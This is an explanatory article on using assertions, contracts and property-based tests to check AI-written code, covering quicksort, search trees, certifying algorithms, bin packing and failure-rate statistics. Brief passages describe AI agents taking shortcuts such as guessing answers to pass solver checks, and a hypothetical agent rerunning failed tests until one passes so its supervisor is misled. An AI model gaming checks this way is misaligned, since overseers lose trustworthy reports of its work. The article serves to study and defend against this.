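# Assertions, contracts and property-based tests as checks on AI-written code

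## What are assertions, contracts and property-based tests?

Assertions, contracts and property-based tests all check a program against a general condition on its behaviour, such as "the output list holds the same elements as the input list". An assertion is a condition written inside the code. The computer evaluates it whenever execution reaches it, and signals an error if it is false. A contract attaches such conditions to a function or a type of object, stating what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. A property-based test runs the code on many automatically generated inputs and checks the condition on each. The more familiar example test runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with one expected output.

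The choice between these checks matters to anyone who supervises an AI that writes code, because reading all of that code soon becomes impossible. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests (proposed changes to the code) to AI. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that undid an earlier change did not rise, which counts against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects. The company had unlimited AI budgets and is probably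 ahead of most companies. Still, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier work in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review.

When nobody reads a change closely, the decision to accept it depends on tests, and example tests cover only the inputs that someone thought of. Hoare observed in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that a programmer tries a program on a reasonably wide variety of cases and then "believes that it will always work". *In praise of property-based testing* (2019), an article by the software developer David MacIver in the magazine Increment, gives a more recent example. It describes a test named for the general claim that a project accepts new users up to its limit of collaborators. The test adds three users, all with email addresses at the same domain, to a project whose limit is three. A failure would disprove the general claim,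 but a pass shows only that it holds for those three users.

A small sorting function shows the same gap in code. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, a benchmark of how well AI agents write property-based tests, use a faulty quicksort as their first illustration. Quicksort picks one element of a list (the pivot), puts the smaller elements before it and the larger ones after it, and sorts those two parts in the same way. Slightly rearranged, their version reads:

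```python
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    smaller = [x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]
    larger = [x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]
    return qsort(smaller) + [p] + qsort(larger)
```

An element equal to the pivot is neither smaller nor larger, and the function drops it. Writing `>=` in place of `>` would repair the fault. Now take the example test `assert qsort([2, 1, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]`. The pivot is 2, the 1 goes before it, the 3 goes after it, and the test passes. So does every other correct example test on a list without repeated elements, however many of them the author writes. (Researchers often plant small faults like this one on purpose, to see whether a set of tests notices. The altered copy of the program is a mutant.)

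### Properties

A property is a condition on a program's behaviour that should hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the general form as

> for all x in X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, X is the set of inputs it could receive, pre(x) is true when the input x is valid, and P is the property, which relates an input to the output f produces for it. The arrow means "implies", so when pre(x) is false, the formula is true whatever the program does.

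For sorting, let X be all lists of integers, every one of them valid. Two natural candidates for P are:

- **Order:** no element of the output is larger than the one after it.
- **Permutation:** the output contains the same values as the input, each the same number of times.

The faulty quicksort satisfies the order property on every input, since dropping elements from a sorted list leaves a sorted list. The order property is therefore too weak, meaning that some wrong program satisfies it. A function that always returns the empty list also satisfies it. The permutation property is too weak on its own as well, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two properties allow exactly one output for each list of integers, so they form a full specification of the result. A specification is the full set of properties that a program is meant to satisfy. Both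 properties apply to any sorting method, so a supervisor can keep them if the AI system later replaces quicksort.

Given the input [0, 0], the faulty function returns [0]. The output is in order, but one zero is missing, so the permutation property fails. An input for which a property fails is called a counterexample.

A property can also be too strong, meaning that some correct program fails it. Suppose a property requires each element of the output to be strictly smaller than the next. A correct sort of [0, 0] returns [0, 0], which violates this property. The faulty quicksort, however, satisfies it on every list. A false alarm is a failed check where the code was right and the property or the input was wrong.

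### Assertions and contracts

In Python, an assertion is the word `assert` followed by a condition. According to Python's reference manual, a false condition raises an error, but Python generates no code for assertions if the user requests optimisation with the option `-O`. Assertions can therefore check real inputs while a program is in use, unless someone has switched them off.

A contract consists of the preconditions, postconditions and invariants of a piece of code. A precondition is what must be true of the input before a call. A postcondition is what must be true of the result if the precondition held. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, gives the example of a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms and 2 metres in each dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing to a customer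 whose package is too heavy. In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the function.

Meyer's programming language, Eiffel, has the keywords `require` for preconditions and `ensure` for postconditions. Python has no such keywords, but assertions at the start and end of a function can check the same conditions.

```python
from collections import Counter

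def checked_qsort(xs):
    assert all(isinstance(x, int) for x in xs)      # precondition
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))  # order
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)               # permutation
    return ys
```

The first assertion requires every element to be an integer. The next line runs the sort. `zip(ys, ys[1:])` pairs each element of the output with its successor, so the second assertion compares every pair of neighbours. The third assertion uses `Counter` to compare how often each value occurs in the output and the input. The last line returns the result only if all three assertions hold.

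Suppose a shop's program uses this function on the prices [40, 15, 40]. Without the contract, `qsort` would return [15, 40], and a sale would silently disappear from the accounts. With the contract, the third assertion fails at the call that went wrong, and the blame falls on `qsort`. If the caller had passed a list containing text, the first assertion would have failed and the caller would have been blamed. The contract can catch the fault even if nobody thought of repeated elements in advance, but only once a list with repeated elements arrives.

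The computer may evaluate only some parts of a contract. In Eiffel, the developer chose which parts to check for each class (a type of object together with its operations), and when Meyer wrote, the default was to check only preconditions. That default would not have caught the missing price.

An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a loop, or between operations on an object. One of Hoare's examples is a loop that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r = x and a quotient q = 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the loop divides 7 by 2, (r, q) goes through (7, 0), (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and r + 2q equals 7 each time. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, which together with the invariant means that q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

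Meyer's example for objects is a tree data structure in which each node may have a left and a right child. The invariant requires each child to record that node as its parent. It must hold after the program creates the node and after every operation that outside code can call. It may fail temporarily during an operation, for instance when the program has attached a child but not yet recorded its parent.

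### Property-based tests

A contract checks only the inputs that reach the function, whereas a property-based test supplies its own inputs, usually before the code goes into use. The test below uses Hypothesis, the main Python library for property-based testing, created by MacIver.

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

integer_lists = st.lists(st.integers())

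@given(integer_lists)
def test_qsort(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The two import lines load the counting tool and the library. `st.lists(st.integers())` is the input generator, which is called a "strategy" in Hypothesis. It draws random lists of integers, which can be empty or contain negative or repeated elements. `@given` passes a newly drawn list to `test_qsort` as `xs` on each run. The body sorts that list and asserts the same two conditions as the contract. The library draws 100 inputs by default, according to Hypothesis' *Quickstart*.

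This test would pass with the order assertion alone, but the permutation assertion fails as soon as a random list contains a repeated value. Hypothesis then reports a "falsifying example" such as `xs=[0, 0]`.

The first failing list is rarely that simple, so Hypothesis shrinks it, which means automatically reducing a counterexample to a smaller one that still fails. It does this by trying simpler variants and keeping those that still fail. If the first failing list is [17, -4, 88, 17, 3], Hypothesis can delete -4, 88 and 3 because [17, 17] also fails, but it can't delete either 17 because a list with one element sorts correctly. It can then change both 17s to 0s, and it stops at [0, 0] because any failing list needs two equal elements and 0 is the simplest integer.

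Shrinking is more useful when the input has many parts. In his article for Increment, MacIver describes a test of a Python interface to Argon2, a password-hashing library. The test drew a password and five settings at random, hashed the password, and checked that the password matched the hash. The shrunken counterexample had an empty password and the lowest allowed value for every setting except the hash length, which was 513. This made the cause easy to find: a fixed-size storage area in the underlying code could not handle hashes longer than 512.

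To shrink a failing input, Hypothesis simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced it and reruns the input generator on the simplified sequence, rather than editing the input directly (MacIver and Donaldson, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*, 2020). Each smaller candidate therefore obeys the rules built into the generator.

Those rules are one way to respect a precondition. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the paper that introduced property-based testing, gives the example of inserting an element into an ordered list, which should leave the list ordered. This property applies only to lists that were already ordered. A tester can generate arbitrary lists and discard the unordered ones, or write a generator that builds only ordered lists. Discarding is easier but wasteful. By default, the QuickCheck tool gave up after 1,000 candidates, and in one run it had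 found only 64 valid lists by then. Most of the lists kept this way are also very short, which makes a pass less informative.

A test that omits a precondition can raise a false alarm by failing on correct code. The Hypothesis tutorial, for example, checks a correct sorting function on lists of integers, and the test passes. When the tutorial also allows floating-point numbers, the test will probably fail on a list such as `[1.0, nan, 0]`. The value `nan` ("not a number") cannot be ordered relative to other numbers, so no output could count as sorted. Excluding `nan` from the input generator fixes the test and makes the missing precondition explicit.

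A contract and a property-based test also work well together. If the test body is just `checked_qsort(xs)`, Hypothesis generates the lists and the contract checks the results. The table shows when each kind of check runs, and on what.

| Check | Inputs | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Example test | One input that the author picked | During testing |
| Property-based test | Many inputs from an input generator | During testing |
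| Assertion | Whatever data the program is handling | Each time execution reaches it, in testing and in use, unless someone has switched it off |
| Precondition | The input of the current call | At the start of each call, if monitoring is on |
| Postcondition | The input and result of the current call | At the end of each call, if monitoring is on |
| Invariant of an object | The object's current state | At the start and end of each operation that outside code can call, if monitoring is on |

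### Origins

Assertions and contracts grew out of attempts to prove programs correct. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, names three founding articles, by Alan Turing (1949), Robert Floyd (1967) and Tony Hoare (1969). Floyd, in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, drew the program as a flowchart and attached to each arrow a statement that should be true whenever execution passes along it. One then proves for each box that if the statement on the way in is true, so is the statement on the way out. Together, these proofs show that if the program's initial values satisfy one condition, its final values satisfy another.

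Hoare extended the method from flowcharts to program text. His notation P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. It does not guarantee that Q finishes. The division loop above runs forever when y is 0, so execution never reaches the postcondition, which therefore cannot fail. Floyd and Hoare used these conditions as steps in a proof that covers every input. Today a computer can check such an argument, making it a formal proof.

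Meyer, who credits both, wrote the conditions into ordinary Eiffel programs and had the computer evaluate them as the programs ran. He saw this monitoring mainly as a debugging aid.

Claessen and Hughes wrote QuickCheck, a tool of about 300 lines, for the programming language Haskell. A property was an ordinary function that returned true or false. For example, one property reversed a list twice and compared the result with the original. QuickCheck ran each property on 100 random cases. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had proposed that programs should always check their own output. Claessen and Hughes knew of this proposal, and QuickCheck could express such checks, but they used the checks for testing and left them out of the finished program.

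The QuickCheck paper describes an early form of shrinking, which a user, Andy Gill, had added because some counterexamples were too large to understand. In a blog post, MacIver (2019) traces automatic reduction to another source, Ralf Hildebrandt and Andreas Zeller's "delta debugging". Their method cuts pieces out of a failing input until removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

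MacIver released Hypothesis for Python in 2015. In April 2026 the Hypothesis project published a collection of 28,928 tests written with the library, drawn from 1,529 code repositories.

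## What can be stated as an executable property, and what cannot?

A test needs a way to tell whether an output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call a procedure that does this a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding one is the oracle problem. An example test uses the expected output as its oracle, but a property-based test runs on random inputs whose expected outputs nobody has worked out.

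*How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a tutorial on writing properties, illustrates the problem with a function that reverses a list. A test for one example is easy to write, since reversing [1, 2, 3] should give [3, 2, 1]. But to predict the result for an arbitrary list, the test would need a second copy of `reverse`. Writing that copy doubles the work, and an author who misunderstood the task may well make the same mistake in both.

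For some programs, nobody knows the correct output for any input. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, who described them as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

The easiest option is to check only that the program does not crash or hang. This works for nearly every program and requires no knowledge of its purpose, but a program can return wrong answers without crashing. In *Happiness U-Curve*, a keynote on checking AI-written software, Kim (2026) argues from work on an authorization system that better test inputs do not solve this problem. Kim's team built an input generator that found 28% more problems before release than a hand-coded one, but people still had to write about 80 checks on the results by hand.

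### Kinds of property

Properties avoid the oracle problem by describing something about the right answer without giving the answer. One property often fits two of the kinds below.

A postcondition relates the result of one call to its input, as the order and permutation properties do for sorting. Sometimes the tester has to construct an input whose result is easy to predict. For example, a test of a function that looks up keys in a data store can insert key 5 with the value "a", then check that looking up 5 returns "a". With a random store and a random key, the tester could find the right result only by doing the lookup.

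An invariant is a condition that must still hold after every operation. Hughes' main example is a binary search tree, which stores pairs of keys and values so that a program can find any key quickly. At every node, all keys in the left branch must be smaller than the node's key, and all keys in the right branch must be larger. Inserting a key, deleting a key and merging two trees must each produce a tree that obeys this rule. The rule is easy to check but far too weak on its own, because operations that always return an empty tree would also pass.

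A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse, which should restore the original. In a talk on testing AI-written code, *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, Keefer (2026) gives the example of asking a model for a function that turns a user's record into text. The property, checked on random names and email addresses, is `deserialize(serialize(user)) == user`. This catches lost or garbled data, but not a text format that no other program can read. An even weaker round trip is the QuickCheck property that reversing a list twice restores it, which also holds for a faulty `reverse` that returns its input unchanged.

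A metamorphic property relates two runs of the same program on different inputs. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, up to rounding, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. However, a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake would also pass. Non-numerical programs can have metamorphic properties too. A search for pages that match A or B should return at least as many pages as a search for A alone.

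Another option is to compare the program with a second implementation, which may be slower, simpler or more trusted. When an AI system rewrites a function to make it faster, the old version can play this role. In *Property-based testing in Python*, de Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues (2026) classified a random sample of 367 property-based tests from open-source projects. Comparison with a trusted implementation was the most common category, at 30%. However, both implementations can share a mistake, which the comparison would then miss.

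An algebraic law is an equation between operations. For example, adding an item to the top of a stack and then removing the top item should give back the original stack. Barr and colleagues quote an early version of this law that makes an exception for a full stack, because the new item does not fit and the removal takes away an older one.

A few laws can sometimes specify an operation completely. Hughes gives two for merging search trees:

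- Merging an empty tree with a tree t gives t.
- Inserting a key into one tree and then merging it with another gives the same contents as merging first and inserting afterwards.

Any tree built by insertions starts empty and grows one key at a time. Applying the second law once per key, and then the first law, therefore determines the contents of every merged tree.

### Which kinds catch the most bugs?

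Hughes compared several of these kinds on eight faulty versions of the search tree. In one version, inserting a key throws away the existing tree. In another, deleting a key also loses the part of the tree above it. In a third, merging sometimes keeps the wrong value when both trees contain the same key.

| Kind of property | Properties written | Faulty versions caught | Average number of random tests before a failure |
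|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 6 | 3 of 8 | Not measured |
| Postcondition | 6 | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | 16, plus 3 weaker variants | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Comparison with a simple model | 5 | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

The invariant missed five faulty versions because they return a correctly ordered tree with the wrong contents. The averages in the last column cover only the properties that detected a given fault. They also leave out one faulty version, in which inserting an existing key creates a duplicate. The input generator built its trees by inserting keys, so this fault corrupted the test inputs and caused false alarms about deletion and merging.

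The model in the last row is a sorted list of keys and values. Each test performs an operation on a tree and the corresponding operation on the list, then checks that the contents match. Five properties, one for each operation, are enough to form a full specification.

Comparison with the model also found faults much faster. One fault in merging took an average of 50 random tests to find with the postcondition and 8.4 with the model, although the two properties are logically equivalent. Each test of the postcondition checks one random key in the merged tree, often one the fault doesn't affect, while each comparison with the model checks every key.

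Metamorphic properties took more work. Hughes first tried the property that inserting two keys in either order gives the same tree. It failed on correct code when the two keys were equal, because the later value should replace the earlier one. After Hughes fixed that, it failed again because the two orders can produce trees with the same contents but different shapes. The final version compares only the contents and treats equal keys separately. Hughes also tried excluding equal keys. This made the property easier to write, but the weaker version missed faults that the full version caught.

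Hughes concludes that testing against a model and checking the invariant is probably the best use of limited time. Metamorphic properties are the fallback when a model would be a lot of work to write, or would resemble the real code so closely that it had the same bugs. Hughes tested only one small data structure with an unusually simple model, and both planted the faults and wrote the properties, so the exact numbers can't be generalized much. The speed difference arose because a property that examines the whole result wastes fewer runs, and that probably holds for other software too.

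### Programs that return evidence

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, especially if the program supplies evidence. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return such evidence, called a "witness", with each output. A short separate program, the checker, accepts the output only if the witness proves it correct for the given input.

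Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Two divisions confirm that 18 divides both numbers, but there might be a larger common divisor. The certifying version also returns the numbers 4 and −5, because

> 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 252 × 4 + 198 × (−5), which equals 18, so it cannot be larger than 18. A user who follows this argument can accept the answer without knowing how the program found 4 and −5 or why such numbers always exist.

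Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a bug in their software library, LEDA. One of its functions checked whether a graph (a set of points joined by lines) is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the function had reported as non-planar, with a drawing of it that had no crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the implementation was not. They changed the function so that it also returns evidence for its answer, which is a layout if the graph is planar and otherwise a part of the graph containing one of two patterns that can't be drawn without crossings. The first version was much slower on large graphs, and they took some time to develop a fast one.

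Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to control AI-written code in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, where AI agents rewrote satisfiability solvers over 70 rounds. A satisfiability solver decides whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. If one does, the solver outputs it, and anyone can check it by substituting it into the formula; otherwise the solver outputs a proof, which an independent program checks.

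Four of the agents' versions failed these correctness checks, and the system discarded them. No version that passed gave a wrong answer on the competition problems. The best one solved 347 problems from the 2025 solver competition, compared with 334 for that year's winner. The checks mattered most when the researchers removed the written rules guiding the agents. The agents then tried shortcuts such as stopping early and guessing that a formula was satisfiable, and many of the resulting solvers failed. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes another system that discards any AI-written solver whose assignments or proofs fail verification.

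Evidence for a "no" can be hard to produce. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a solver for a richer type of formula, which can include equations between terms. The agent easily set up a check for "satisfiable" answers. For "unsatisfiable" answers, the researchers wanted proofs that the proof checker Lean would accept, and they got 285 from 4,169 attempts. Most attempts failed because Lean's automatic proof tools timed out or failed to find a proof, and the researchers found no erroneous proofs. To find bugs, they relied on comparing the solver's answers with an established solver's on random formulas.

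McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, but for many problems nobody has found a suitable witness. Some checks, such as Freivalds' randomized check of matrix products, need no witness but have a small chance of error.

### A worked example: bin packing

Many tasks need several properties, some much easier to check than others. Bin packing means fitting items of given sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. Keefer asked an AI model for a bin-packing solver that would "run as fast as possible". The model wrote a well-known approximation, which sorts the items from largest to smallest and puts each one into the first bin with enough room. Keefer had wanted the smallest possible number of bins, which this method does not guarantee.

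For bins of capacity 10 and items of sizes 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3, the approximation puts both 4s into the first bin, which leaves no room for a 3. Three of the 3s go into the second bin, and the last one needs a third bin. The best packing uses two bins, each holding 4 + 3 + 3.

Keefer treats this as a model filling a gap in the request with an unstated assumption. The request did not mention an approximation, though asking for maximum speed arguably invites one. The model described the method in a comment at the top of the code, so a careful reader could have noticed the approximation. A property would have exposed the problem without anyone reading the code.

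It is easy to check that a packing is valid:

```python
from collections import Counter

def is_valid(size, items, bins):
    packed = [x for b in bins for x in b]
    return (all(sum(b) <= size for b in bins)
            and Counter(packed) == Counter(items))
```

The third line of code collects the contents of all the bins into one list. The function then checks that no bin is overfull and that every item appears in the packing exactly as often as in the input. This takes one pass over the packing. But the three-bin packing above is valid, and so is a packing that gives every item its own bin.

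Checking that a packing uses the fewest possible bins is much harder. Sometimes a simple sum is enough. The six items above have a total size of 20, so they need at least two bins of capacity 10. But three items of size 6 have a total size of only 18 and still need three bins.

Keefer's test therefore compares the fast solver with a reference implementation. It uses at most 15 items and a capacity of at most 10, so the reference can be a slow solver that tries every packing. The central line is:

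```python
assert pack(bin_size, elements) == reference(bin_size, elements)
```

If both functions return lists of bins, this property is too strong. Suppose the capacity is 10 and the items are 5, 4, 3 and 2. One function may return [[5, 4], [3, 2]] and the other [[5, 3, 2], [4]]. Both packings use two bins, which is the minimum, but the assertion fails. Comparing the number of bins removes this false alarm:

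```python
bins = pack(bin_size, elements)
assert is_valid(bin_size, elements, bins)
assert len(bins) == len(reference(bin_size, elements))
```

The validity check is still needed, because a function that returned the right number of empty bins would satisfy the last line. On the six items above, the last line compares 3 with 2 and fails, which shows that the function only approximates the best packing.

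The tests still leave some decisions open. The model's code puts any item larger than a bin into an overfull bin of its own, though it could have reported an error instead. Keefer's input generator never draws such an item, so the test passes either way. Agreement on 15 items also does not prove that the solver finds the best packing for 1,000. Since nobody knows an exact method that is fast on all inputs, a user with large inputs might prefer the approximation. According to the model's comment, the approximation never needs more than 11/9 of the minimum number of bins, plus one, and a test can check this limit as a property on small inputs.

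### What is hard to state as a property

Keefer acknowledges that the talk's examples were easy to specify and says that how to handle messier software is an open question. *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) reports 30 interviews with developers experienced in the method at the trading firm Jane Street. Nearly all of them liked it, but they used it mainly where properties were especially easy to identify. In the talk *Properties for the People*, Pierce (2026), a co-author of the study, lists the few patterns these developers relied on most: comparing two implementations, checking invariants, round trips, and simple equations between operations. Pierce adds that properties are "not a natural fit for every situation".

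Effects outside the function are one difficulty. Hughes' methods are for code whose result depends only on its input and that changes nothing else. When an operation changes stored data, the test has to run sequences of operations and compare the stored data with a model after each operation. Tools exist for this, but the properties are harder to write. If the code charges credit cards or sends emails, the test usually needs a stand-in for the bank or the mail service. A pass then shows that the code works with the stand-in, which may differ from the real service.

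A test also cannot check behaviour that it does not observe. Barr and colleagues count anything a tester can measure as observable, including database contents, running time and the heat a computer gives off, but someone has to decide what to measure. For example, a login function could accept exactly the right passwords and also copy each one into a log file. Every property of its return value would hold, and a test would catch the leak only if its author had thought to check the log file. Other conditions, such as "it eventually finishes", cannot be refuted by running the code. A program that has not finished after an hour might still finish later, so testers usually set a time limit instead.

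Taste and usability depend on how people react. A test can check that every button on a web page has a label and that no two pieces of text overlap, but a page that passes can still confuse its visitors. No property can establish that a summary of an article is good, either. A test can check that the summary is shorter than the article and that every number in it appears in the article. The second check would catch some invented figures, but it would also raise a false alarm if the summary rounded 4,169 to "about 4,000". Someone has to read the summary to judge the rest. Barr and colleagues also treat human judgement as the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate.

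Sometimes nobody has decided what the program should do. Suppose a customer has a 10% discount and a €5 voucher for a €100 order. The price is €85 if the discount is applied first and €85.50 if the voucher is. Either rule is easy to write as a property, but the shop's owner has to choose one. Trying to write the property or seeing a test fail can reveal a missing decision like this. One developer at Jane Street pointed out that a property sometimes fails because the specification is wrong, not the code.

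## How much does passing many random inputs show?

Even a perfect property catches a fault only if the input generator draws an input that triggers it. Suppose a random input triggers the fault with probability p, and the test draws each input independently of the others. One input misses the fault with probability 1 − p, two inputs both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n inputs all miss it with probability

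> (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 1,000 random inputs, a test that tries 200 inputs has about an 82% chance of missing it (0.999²⁰⁰). Hypothesis' default of 100 inputs would miss it 90% of the time. A test needs about 3,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | All 100 tests pass | All 1,000 tests pass | All 10,000 tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.003% | Practically never | Practically never |
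| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Finding a fault that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many tests. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) therefore advises programmers chasing a rare bug to look for a test that fails more often, which helps more than repeating the old one.

That advice works because p depends on the property and the input generator as well as on the fault. Hughes used both a postcondition and a model to test for the same fault in merging search trees. With the postcondition, p was roughly 1/50, so 100 tests would miss the fault 13% of the time. With the model, p was roughly 1/8.4, so 100 tests would miss it about three times in a million.

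The input generator can matter even more. The faulty quicksort fails on any list with a repeated value. If the generator draws five integers between 0 and 99, about 9.7% of lists have a repeat, and a run of 100 tests would miss the fault about once in 26,000 runs. If it draws them evenly from all 32-bit numbers, only about one list in 430 million has a repeat, and 100 tests will almost certainly miss the fault.

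### Estimating the failure rate after a clean run

A tester usually doesn't know p, but can work backwards from a run in which all n tests passed. A high failure rate would make such a run unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the tester looks for the p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is close when p is small. After 200 passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 passes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) applies the same formula to a target of one failure in a billion, which takes 3 billion passes.

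The 95% describes the method, not the chance that a particular program meets the bound. Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 functions, each with a fault that 1.5% of inputs trigger. About 49 of them will pass 200 tests, and all 49 are faulty.

Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to such research, warns that zero cases do not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises checking how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. In software, how thoroughly tests look for faults depends on the property they check. The faulty quicksort would pass 30,000 tests of the order property, which would bound how often its output is out of order but not how often it has lost an element.

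The bound also assumes that the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. Ray and Thakkar point out that it no longer holds if the tester watches the results and stops when they look good. For example, an AI agent might respond to a failed test by running it again with new random inputs. If 1.5% of inputs trigger the fault, a run of 200 tests passes about 5% of the time, so the agent has an even chance of a clean run within 14 attempts. A supervisor who sees only the last run would be misled. (Statisticians have developed bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops, at the cost of somewhat more tests.)

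### Test inputs and real inputs

These figures all apply only to inputs drawn the way the test draws them. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor that receives mostly small numbers. The most common is 1, and each number after it is 10% less common than the one before. The monitor's fault can occur only at 50 or above, which covers about 0.6% of real inputs. A test that drew evenly from 1 to 100 would take about half its inputs from that range, and could greatly overstate how often the monitor fails in use. The same test could understate the effect of a fault that occurred only at 1, since that number makes up 10% of real inputs but only 1% of the test's.

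The 3/n bound therefore applies to real use only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in real use. The Hypothesis documentation page *Domain and distribution* explains that the library's developers aim for neither a uniform nor a realistic distribution, because they want to find a failing input as quickly as possible. So 100 passes in Hypothesis don't show that users will meet a failure less than 3% of the time.

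Plain random testing will almost never find a fault that occurs on only one value. If a function fails on one 64-bit number, a computer that tests a million random numbers per second would need about 585,000 years on average to find it. Such a fault may not matter if real inputs are random too. But if a login function also accepts one secret password, anyone who knows that password can trigger the fault every time, even though random passwords almost never would.

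### How input generators reach rare inputs

Some values cause trouble far more often than others, so input generators favour them. When Hypothesis draws integers, it gives extra weight to the ends of the allowed range. It also collects constants from the source code, since a program that treats 513 specially probably contains 513 somewhere. To find bugs that need two equal values, it copies one part of an input over another. According to Hypothesis' *Changelog*, a release in January 2026 also made powers of 2 more common. These methods would find many secret passwords that appear in the code as plain text, but not one stored only as a hash, a scrambled form from which nobody can easily recover the password.

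When valid inputs are rare, the tester may need a custom input generator. Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026), whose platform *Etna* compares ways of generating inputs, say that simply discarding invalid inputs is enough to find all of Hughes' faults in binary search trees. It works less well for red-black trees, which must also obey rules that keep them balanced, and they call it hopeless for C programs whose behaviour the language fully defines. A generator that builds only valid data can be very effective, but some are so hard to write that they count as research results.

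How often each kind of input appears also matters. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa and Garg, 2025) adjusted these frequencies automatically to make inputs more varied and more often valid, and found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster. Hypothesis lets users choose which inputs are possible but not how often each appears. Its developers argue that people concentrate too much on the bugs they already suspect, and recommend allowing as wide a range of inputs as possible.

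If the input generator can never produce the triggering input, p is zero and no number of tests will find the bug. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the testing of Cedar, a language for writing access rules. Most of the team's tests ran on millions of generated inputs. Together the tests found 21 bugs but missed some others, and the team acknowledges that they cannot find bugs outside the scope of the input generators. The inputs from one generator ran every line of the tested code, but many of them exercised only the error-handling code.

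Some limits on random testing are mathematical. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no fast generator of unsatisfiable formulas can produce all of them. Someone testing a satisfiability solver on such formulas therefore has to accept a slow generator or one that leaves some out. Satisfiable formulas don't have this problem, because a generator can quickly produce any of them by picking a solution first and building the formula around it.

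A coverage-guided tool records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches a new part, and makes further inputs by altering the ones it kept. Suppose a program crashes on the four characters `BUG!` and compares them one at a time. A random four-byte input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of causing the crash. With coverage guidance, the first correct character takes the program to a new line of code, so the tool keeps that input and alters it to find the second character. If it changes one randomly chosen byte at a time, it needs about 4,000 tries to find all four. Coverage guidance doesn't help if the program compares all four characters in one step, because no partly correct input reaches new code.

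Coverage guidance comes from fuzzing, an older practice of feeding a program random data until it crashes. The blogger nelhage argues in *Property-Based Testing Is Fuzzing* that property-based testing and fuzzing are essentially the same, since an assertion turns any broken property into a crash. But they can be awkward to combine. *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026) describes how a small change to an early random choice can make an input generator produce a completely different input, so the tool loses the progress it had made.

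For small inputs, a tool can test every case. There are only 40 lists of up to three elements whose values are all 0, 1 or 2. One of them is [0, 0], so testing all 40 is certain to expose the faulty quicksort. Passing every case proves the property for those cases, but the number of cases grows quickly with larger inputs. There are over 11 billion lists of up to ten single-digit numbers.

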